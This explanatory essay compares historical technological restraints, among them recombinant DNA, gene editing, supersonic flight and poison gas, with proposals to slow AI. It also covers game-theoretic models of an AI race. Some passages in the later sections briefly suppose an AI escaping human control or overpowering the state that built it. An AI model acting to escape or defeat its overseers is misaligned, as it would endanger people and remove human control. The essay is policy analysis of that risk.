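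Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, did not think goodwill would have held scientists to the Asilomar agreements for much longer. Only about 16 months after the conference, he issued the recombinant DNA guidelines before finishing an environmental review, partly because the agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", as he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

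The NIH soon loosened the guidelines. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and lowered the containment levels for others. The NIH relaxed the rules twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research using K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of all studies.

Competition from Europe helped persuade the NIH to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), when the Americans called for the moratorium, some European researchers suspected them of trying to keep the field to themselves. Advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading scientists, later pressed the NIH to relax its rules. In 1977 France was ready to allow an experiment with virus DNA at containment level P3, while the American rules required the stricter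 P4. That December, a British scientist told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing studies that the United States still prohibited, and *The New York Times* reported it. A month later, virologists from both sides of the Atlantic met in England and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations.

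The Europeans were right about the risk, but they had made up their minds early. In February 1976, before the NIH issued its guidelines, the advisers called them "the upper limit of stringency necessary". They also planned an experiment to test the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria. In 1980 they discussed the results, which showed that none of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. The rules had first been relaxed a year earlier. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Because the fear turned out to be mistaken, this case doesn't show whether the rules would have survived the same competition if the danger had been real.

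The restraint caused only a short delay. Some researchers found ways around the rules, as Stephen Hall describes in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). In 1978 a Harvard team traveled to a high-containment laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene. Genentech, a new biotechnology company, instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated more leniently. Genetically engineered insulin won American approval in 1982, eight years after Berg's letter.

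That year, the NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. The members reasoned that the 1972 convention already covered such work, although Soviet scientists had been doing it for years.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that once laboratory work looked safe, the NIH committee began reviewing proposals to put genes into human patients. In 1985 it announced that it would not, for the time being, consider changes that a patient's children would inherit. A 1997 Council of Europe convention prohibits heritable changes, but it binds only the countries that have ratified it, and Britain and Germany have not. Since December 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though Congress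 has to renew this provision with each year's budget. China had guidelines against the practice from 2003, but no specific criminal penalty.

For most of this period the limits restrained little, because nobody knew how to edit an embryo's genes precisely. That changed in 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly accurate tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Scientists reacted much as they had in the 1970s. In both cases, according to *Trust in Science*, informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on certain uses and then to a large conference. The gene-editing conference, held in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

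The restraint lasted three more years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. He had recruited couples using a forged ethics approval, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not alert the authorities. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

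No one has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo, but some people now want to make embryo editing a business. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to prevent inherited disease. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar aims. In May 2025, three international societies and trade groups for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

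The restraint on cloning people has held better. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries outlawed it. The United States never passed a federal ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning was not binding. Nobody inspects the world's fertility clinics for clones, yet in almost thirty years no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have created one but offered no proof.

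Cloning is also difficult and dangerous, so it is hard to tell how much restraint has held back human cloning. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys with the method used for Dolly the sheep, in 2018, 79 implanted embryos led to two healthy births. At that rate, a doctor trying to clone a human would have to put many women through failed pregnancies, and infertile couples have safer ways to have a child. Parents may have more reason to want gene editing, which could give them a child without a particular disease.

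### Supersonic flight over the United States

An aircraft that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government tested the public's tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a ban in 1970 and put it into effect in April 1973. Civil aircraft of any nationality could no longer fly faster than sound over American land without special permission, though military aircraft still could.

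The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was easy to enforce because airliners fly on known routes under radar and people below can hear a sonic boom. The airlines that flew Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, followed the rule throughout its commercial life, from 1976 to 2003. Concorde crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound and slowed down before it reached the American coast.

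The ban removed much of the market for supersonic airliners, but it was only one of their problems. Congress stopped funding Boeing's version in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect, and later that year the price of oil rose sharply. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes.

Because the rule limited speed instead of noise, it would also have kept a quieter supersonic plane below the speed of sound over land. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond made this argument against the ban in *Make America Boom Again* (2016), a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a test plane faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June Trump ordered the aviation agency to repeal the ban within 180 days and to replace it with a noise standard.

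The ban on supersonic passenger flights over the United States lasted 52 years before a president ordered its end. In that time it prevented all routine flights of this kind and probably delayed quieter aircraft, but it didn't stop anyone from knowing how to build a supersonic airliner.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

People who think a country can give up a powerful weapon often point to Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, tells how the Japanese learned from Portuguese visitors in 1543 how to make firearms. Within a few decades they were using thousands of guns in battle. Then the Tokugawa family won Japan's long civil wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603. Their government concentrated gunsmiths in a few places, required official permission for orders and gradually bought fewer guns. In Perrin's account, Japan's warriors went back to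 the sword for more than two centuries.

There was no 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, although *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on technological restraint, lists one. Even Perrin describes a slow decline with no single moment of abolition, and historians of Japan question whether the country gave up guns at all. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell shows that farmers kept guns to drive off wild boar and deer, and that the authorities licensed and counted these guns much as they did other farm equipment. Regional lords also kept guns in their armories.

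After its government crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for over two hundred years and allowed very little foreign trade. With no enemy to fight, its rulers had little reason to pay for better weapons. Japanese guns changed little while European and American ones improved greatly.

Japan's apparent restraint on firearms ended after American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that the country open its ports. Faced with a stronger power, regional lords and the shogun's government rushed to buy modern rifles, and both sides used them in the civil war of 1868. At most, the restraint delayed the improvement of Japanese firearms, and a long peace would probably have done much the same without any rules.

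### Poison gas

Governments tried to ban gas warfare before anyone had waged it on a large scale. In a declaration at The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Britain, France, Germany and Russia had all accepted it by 1907, but the United States refused. The declaration applied only in wars between parties to it, set up no inspections, and did not stop anyone from preparing to use gas.

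The 1899 Hague declaration against projectiles that spread poison gas failed in the first big war among its members. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that it had not broken the declaration's wording because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain and France soon used gas too, and both sides went on to fire it in shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million.

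The next limit, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. During the Second World War, the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use it in battle against each other. Nazi Germany did, however, murder huge numbers of people with gas in its death camps. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens.

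The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger. It bans production and possession as well as use, and an international organization set up under it inspects chemical plants and military sites. It has 193 members. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of the more than 70,000 tonnes that members had declared. But Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013, and international inspectors concluded that it had not declared its whole program.

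Agreements to restrict weapons take a long time to negotiate. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing chemical weapons in 1968 and finished the text of the convention in 1992. Talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years just to reach an agreement to start drafting rules, in November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

### Prevented, delayed or failed

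Several of these cases are hard to classify, so the table below counts a restraint as failed only if a party that had accepted it violated it on a large scale. By this test, the Soviet Union's dozens of weapons facilities count as a failure, while the births of three gene-edited children in China count only as a breach. Human cloning and gene editing have separate rows because they turned out differently. "Prevented so far" describes the outcome, which may have had other causes besides the restraint.

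All seven cases are famous, so the share in each group can't be read as a success rate. *Paths Untaken*, despite its mistake about Japan, reasonably argues that weapons governments considered but never built tend to remain obscure, so a list of well-known cases may leave out many successes. It may also leave out proposed limits that never got far enough to fail.

| Outcome | Restraint | How long it held | What happened |
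|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented so far | Spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970, with exceptions | Nine states have the bomb, and many others could build one |
| Prevented so far | Cloning people | Since 1997 | No confirmed births |
| Delayed | Recombinant DNA research | Seven-month pause, then rules that loosened from 1979 | Research resumed and proved safe |
| Delayed | Heritable gene editing | From 1985 to 2018, though feasible only from about 2012 | Three known births, and companies now pursuing it |
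| Delayed | Civil supersonic flight over US land | From 1973 to the repeal order of 2025 | Concorde had to slow down before it reached the American coast |
| Delayed at most | Firearms in Japan | Over 200 years, with no actual ban | Rapid rearmament after 1853 |
| Failed | Biological weapons | Never, in the Soviet Union | A large secret program |
| Failed | Poison gas, under the 1899 declaration | Until 1915 | Large-scale use by both sides, with stronger bans later |

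## What made restraints last, and does AI share those features?

Seven famous cases are too few to show how often restraint works. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law, has collected about 160 possible cases of people delaying, abandoning or never building a technology, though he says many need much more study. He introduced the project in *Paths Untaken*, the Verfassungsblog essay that mistakenly lists a Japanese ban on guns.

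Maas concludes that restraint is more common than you would predict from rational self-interest, or than people at the time often expected. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but the United States never built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

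Maas calls restraint for AI a backup strategy that may not yet be desirable, and he does not go as far as recommending it. He doubts that AI has the features that made restraint easier in the past. Governments and companies more readily dropped technologies that would take a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing before they were finished. A nuclear-powered aircraft is useless until it flies, whereas AI companies have sold their models for years without reaching human level.

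### Restraint or lack of interest

Many of the technologies on such a list may have failed for ordinary reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles soon did the same job without a crew. *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought gasoline cars were more masculine, but the electric cars also couldn't go very far on their batteries. The essay even includes the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving. It appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, because nobody had thought of it sooner.

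Cases like these can greatly inflate the apparent success rate of restraint. Maas's list alone isn't enough to calculate a rate, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to hold back. Suppose a historian compiles a fuller list of 100 technologies that someone wanted to stop. Sixty never came into use and 40 did, so restraint seems to have worked 60 percent of the time. But 45 of the 60 didn't work or would have lost money. Nobody would have built those anyway, so they aren't evidence about restraint. Removing them leaves 15 successes out of 55, or about 27 percent.

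Technologies that nobody built are easy to forget, which also biases the rate in the other direction. Maas adds that people tend to misread real restraint, assuming that a government that gave up a technology must have known it would never work. If the historian searched the archives and found 15 more workable technologies that someone had stopped, the rate would rise again.

| List | Held back | Built anyway | Share held back |
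|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 technologies | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Without the 45 that didn't work or pay | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| With 15 forgotten cases added | 30 | 40 | 43% |

Nobody has studied the real cases closely enough to know which correction is larger. But AI works and earns money, so the most useful cases for predicting its future are those where someone gave up a real gain.

### Giving up something valuable

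The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because of the harm to others. The group has investigated three. Its list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names about a dozen more that look plausible, including airships and fracking, but the group has not examined them.

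The largest of the three is geoengineering, which here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. In 2021, environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected to a Harvard balloon flight over Sweden that would not have released any particles, and the researchers postponed it.

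The second case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

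These examples show that society can forgo enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence about what a company would give up. Pfizer would have gained little from selling its vaccine a month earlier, because demand would still have been there a month later. AI Impacts considers such small private gains the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies and their investors expect to collect much of AI's value themselves, so they are more tempted.

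The cases help explain how successful restraints work. People blame regulators for approving dangerous products but rarely for blocking useful ones, so regulators lean toward refusing. Social norms then make it unthinkable to defy them, and an executive who built a reactor without a license would face consequences far worse than the fine.

Restrictions on use can also hold back development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970, and costs stopped falling. AI Impacts is unsure whether restricting the use of AI would slow its development in the same way, because a developer may be able to make a system more dangerous without deploying it widely.

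A norm within a small community can also end abruptly. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI research long ago passed the point where a few scientists could keep a subject off limits.

Grace, who questioned the value of winning an AI race, also cites cases where people were slow to pursue something valuable. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Nobody was holding penicillin back, though, so its delay wasn't restraint. AI also has far more money and talent behind it than penicillin had in the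 1930s.

### What 53 treaties achieved

Case studies leave a lot of room for choosing convenient examples. Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law at York University in Toronto, led a ten-year review that tried to avoid this by collecting every statistical study of what treaties achieve. He and his colleagues published it in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. As he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. About 82 of them gave enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, according to his coauthor Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

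The studies measured outcomes as different as child labor and migration, so the team put them on a common scale by dividing each effect by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. If a treaty seems to cut child labor by 2 percentage points and the standard error is 1 point, the score is 2, which would rarely happen by chance. If the standard error is 4 points, the score is 0.5. The score therefore measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, and a low score may mean only that the data were poor.

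Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable effect on average. Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labor afterward, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

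Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. A treaty had enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, on a country that broke it. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* concludes that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

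That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case their intentions, rather than the penalties, would explain why they complied. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. An AI agreement between the United States and China alone would be more like those.

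Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to work better, which is encouraging if only a handful of countries can build the most capable AI systems. Studies that measured a treaty's effect at signing found larger effects than those that looked at ratification, and those that looked at entry into force found no effect. Hoffman and Poirier think this means that negotiating changes governments' behavior more than the law does. It could also mean that governments sign treaties when they are about to change their behavior anyway.

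### Why some arms limits hold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to limit weapons, from ancient India to the present. They argue that success depends on whether governments want a limit and whether they can keep one.

Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror when deciding whether they want a limit. Nuclear weapons are worse than gas in every way, but they are so effective that the states that have them won't give them up. Gas is also useful, since soldiers fight badly in masks, but most armies can manage without it. In 1139 Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but the weapon let an untrained commoner kill an armored knight, and within decades it was in wide use.

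Whether they can keep a limit depends on four things:

- The line between what is allowed and forbidden has to be clear. "No gas" is easier to keep than a rule that permits some uses of gas.
- Armed forces have to be able to comply during a war. Limits on submarine attacks and on bombing cities collapsed partly because they were so hard to follow in combat.
- Each side needs some way to see what the other is doing, though this need not involve formal inspections.
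- The fewer countries that have to agree, the better.

Scharre and Lamberth found that it made little or no difference whether a limit was legally binding. They think armies in wartime hold back because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. This seems to conflict with Hoffman's finding on enforcement, but both suggest that violations need to have consequences, whether from a court or from an adversary with its own stock of gas. Visibility helps only if someone is willing to act on what they see, which may be why transparency rules alone did so little in Hoffman's review.

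Scharre and Lamberth's framework fits past cases well, but they built it knowing how those cases had turned out. Analysts may also infer a weapon's military value from whether armies gave it up, which would make the explanation circular. Scharre and Lamberth call Japan's abandonment of guns one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever, although historians doubt that it happened. Their emphasis on military value is better supported, because two earlier reviews by other scholars also ranked a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor.

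Limits on new technologies are harder to write because nobody knows how the technology will develop. Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to base such limits on a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, which can change. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is defined by purpose and has lasted, while the 1899 ban on gas projectiles didn't cover gas released from cylinders. A limit on AI training compute is based on a technical detail, and better algorithms could make it obsolete. But a limit based on purpose, such as "no AI that could escape human control", is much harder to apply to a particular training run.

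### How AI rates

Both this paper and a later version, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), deal with military uses of AI. A limit on how capable AI may become would also restrict civilian companies, so commercial value and substitutes matter too. Among the six factors below, AI's one clear advantage for restraint is that few organizations can build the most capable systems. The ratings are judgments and can't simply be added up, because a very valuable technology may be hard to limit even if everything else is favorable.

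| Factor | A limit lasts longer if | AI in December 2026 | As AI nears human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and commercial value | Builders lose little by stopping | Bad, but disputed | Worse, unless leaders expect to lose control of it |
| Capable actors | There are few | Good at the frontier | Good at first, then worse as costs fall |
| Visibility of the work | Outsiders can see it | Mixed, and disputed | Probably worse |
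| Separability | Dangerous uses differ clearly from ordinary ones | Bad, but disputed | Probably worse |
| Moral aversion | People find the technology repugnant | Mixed | Could go either way |
| Substitutes | Something else can do the job | Fairly good | Worse |

People who disagree about AI's value, such as Trump and Grace, mostly disagree about whether its builders could control it. As AI nears human level, people who expect to control it value it more, while those who don't grow more afraid of it. The rating could therefore change quickly if leaders changed their minds about the risk of losing control. That never happened with nuclear weapons, because they can't act on their own against the countries that own them.

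The number of capable actors depends on the kind of AI. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth called AI widely available, which is true of ordinary software for recognizing images or planning repairs, but not of frontier models. Frontier models need advanced chips, which come from a few companies. In 2020 the United States used its control of chipmaking equipment to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan. But such controls give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry.

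AI may also leave less room for failure than other technologies. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries counts as a success by Kennedy's standard. A limit on AI would have failed if nine developers built systems that nobody could control, and it might fail if even one did.

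Data centers are hard to hide, but AI Impacts notes that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Scharre and Lamberth add that a government could change its software after inspectors left. They see more promise in tracking chips. Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program, but if AI takes over more of a developer's research, fewer people will know what the developer is doing and be able to reveal it.

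Dangerous AI is also hard to separate from ordinary AI. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. They are more hopeful about banning specific military uses, since governments banned exploding bullets without banning chemistry. Aguirre's limit on computation would at least be clear, but it would separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones only as long as dangerous systems need a lot of computation. As systems become more general, their builders' stated purposes also become a poorer guide to what the systems could do.

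Moral aversion that built up over time has helped other limits last. Hindu texts condemned poisoned arrows more than 2,000 years ago, and Scharre and Lamberth think this long-standing aversion helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. AI has no such tradition against it, and many people use it every day, although most Americans tell pollsters they want it to develop more carefully. A disaster could make people more averse to AI. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident of 2011, and critics of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

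Fear does not always lead to restraint, though. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The letter helped start the American bomb project, which was meant to beat Germany's, but the German project never became a sustained effort.

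A limit is easier to keep when there are substitutes for what it rules out. Germany could still get electricity from coal, gas and wind when it closed its last nuclear plants in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. Armies that gave up blinding lasers can still use weaker ones that temporarily dazzle an enemy. A cap on AI capability would leave existing models in use, and people can still do most of what the next model would do, though more slowly and at greater cost. These substitutes will be less adequate once AI can do things that neither people nor earlier models can. If a more capable system could cure a disease that nothing else can, patients would die each year the limit stayed in place, and they and their families would have a strong reason to want it lifted.

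## Would rival states accept a limit?

American politicians and AI companies give much the same reason for not slowing down, which is that China won't hold back even if the United States does. A government that believes this may refuse a limit even if it thinks the race is dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that reasoning is sound.

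### A race between careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

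A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1), with µ = 1.5, know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both choose the same safety level s and one then cuts its own by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the gain is 0.0067 × s. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. At s = 0.9 the gain is 0.006, so the team benefits from cutting. The teams stop cutting at s = 0.75, where the gain equals the loss, and the race ends in disaster 25 percent of the time. Had both chosen total safety, each would still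 have had an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
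| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Each of five equal teams would win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a large field is less likely to have a weak winner.

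Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts its precautions sharply. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Halving the enmity raises that level to 0.6. Amodei's plan to slow American companies by no more than their lead over China follows the same logic.

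Rivals who can see each other's work can also check whether a promise is being kept, but the model leaves out this benefit of knowledge. Teams in the model also have no way to make such a promise, although Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a possible solution.

### If the winner would lose control

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the usual argument for racing, which is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage so decisive that even nuclear weapons could not deter it. For that to be true, AI would have to advance too quickly for other countries to catch up. But such rapid progress would also leave very little time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might attack the project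 before it was finished, and that whoever ran a successful project could overthrow their own government.

They conclude that two states aware of these dangers face a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A state that holds back gets | 10 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 2 | 1 |

Each side does better by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 10 and racing yields 2; if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing while the rival held back would yield more than mutual restraint, so each side would race whatever it expected.

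A state does not have to trust its rival completely. If the rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is the better choice when 10q > 2q + (1 − q), or when q is above about 11 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above 50 percent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control would have to be before a state preferred to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of losing control of the winning system. Pausing means taking every precaution, though somebody still wins. If two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest both pause, each wins half the time. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. By the paper's formulas, neither state gains by breaking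 a mutual pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if it would be more than 8.9 times as bad.

A state that is behind is harder to persuade. If it had a 10 percent chance of winning under a mutual pause, it could raise that to 33 percent by racing while the leader paused. It would prefer to pause only if losing control were at least about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. The leader, with a 90 percent chance, would be content with a mutual pause however bad losing control would be. The model suggests that China would be the harder of the two to convince if both governments feared losing control equally.

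The outcome in these models depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, think fear of losing control is rising. They cite opinion polls, the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and in September 2026 called the warnings exaggerated. Leaders may also accept that uncontrolled AI would be catastrophic but trust their own engineers to control it. Katzke and Futerman make a good case against racing for decisive military power. Their case is weaker against a government that only wants to stay somewhat ahead in AI, which they say was the dominant American view when they wrote.

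### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of sabotage might restrain rival states even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now heads AI at Meta, describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the effort. They could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb data centers. Expecting this, no state would make such a bid. The three think this already roughly describes the situation among the major powers. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centers far from cities.

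The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a company can begin recursive self-improvement in data centers it already has, with no visible event to mark the start. Deterrence also requires a state to know what will trigger an attack, so that it can avoid triggering one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants superintelligence development stopped, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

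Sabotage might also set a rival back too little to deter it. Copies of the model stored elsewhere and the knowledge of how to train it would survive the destruction of a data center, so the rival could resume within months or a few years. The threat is weaker than mutual assured destruction, under which an attacker would lose its cities.

Attempts at sabotage could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack, especially a non-nuclear one, because it expected the fighting not to escalate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Deterrence could discourage a very open bid for dominance, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement. Leaders frightened enough to bomb a data center would also have a strong reason to negotiate first.

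### Washington and Beijing in 2026

By late September 2026, the Chinese and US governments had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, less than two weeks after Amodei's first call to slow down. He said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Calling for human control is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

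Chinese leaders also have reason to distrust American calls for restraint, just as some European biologists were suspicious of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. Amodei wants to slow AI down and keep advanced chips out of China, and that combination must look self-serving from Beijing.

By the end of the visit on September 25, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, continue the dialogue in November, and speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint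 action is very difficult because both value AI for competing with each other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had modest aims for the November talks, expecting the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical conversations but nothing to announce, IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

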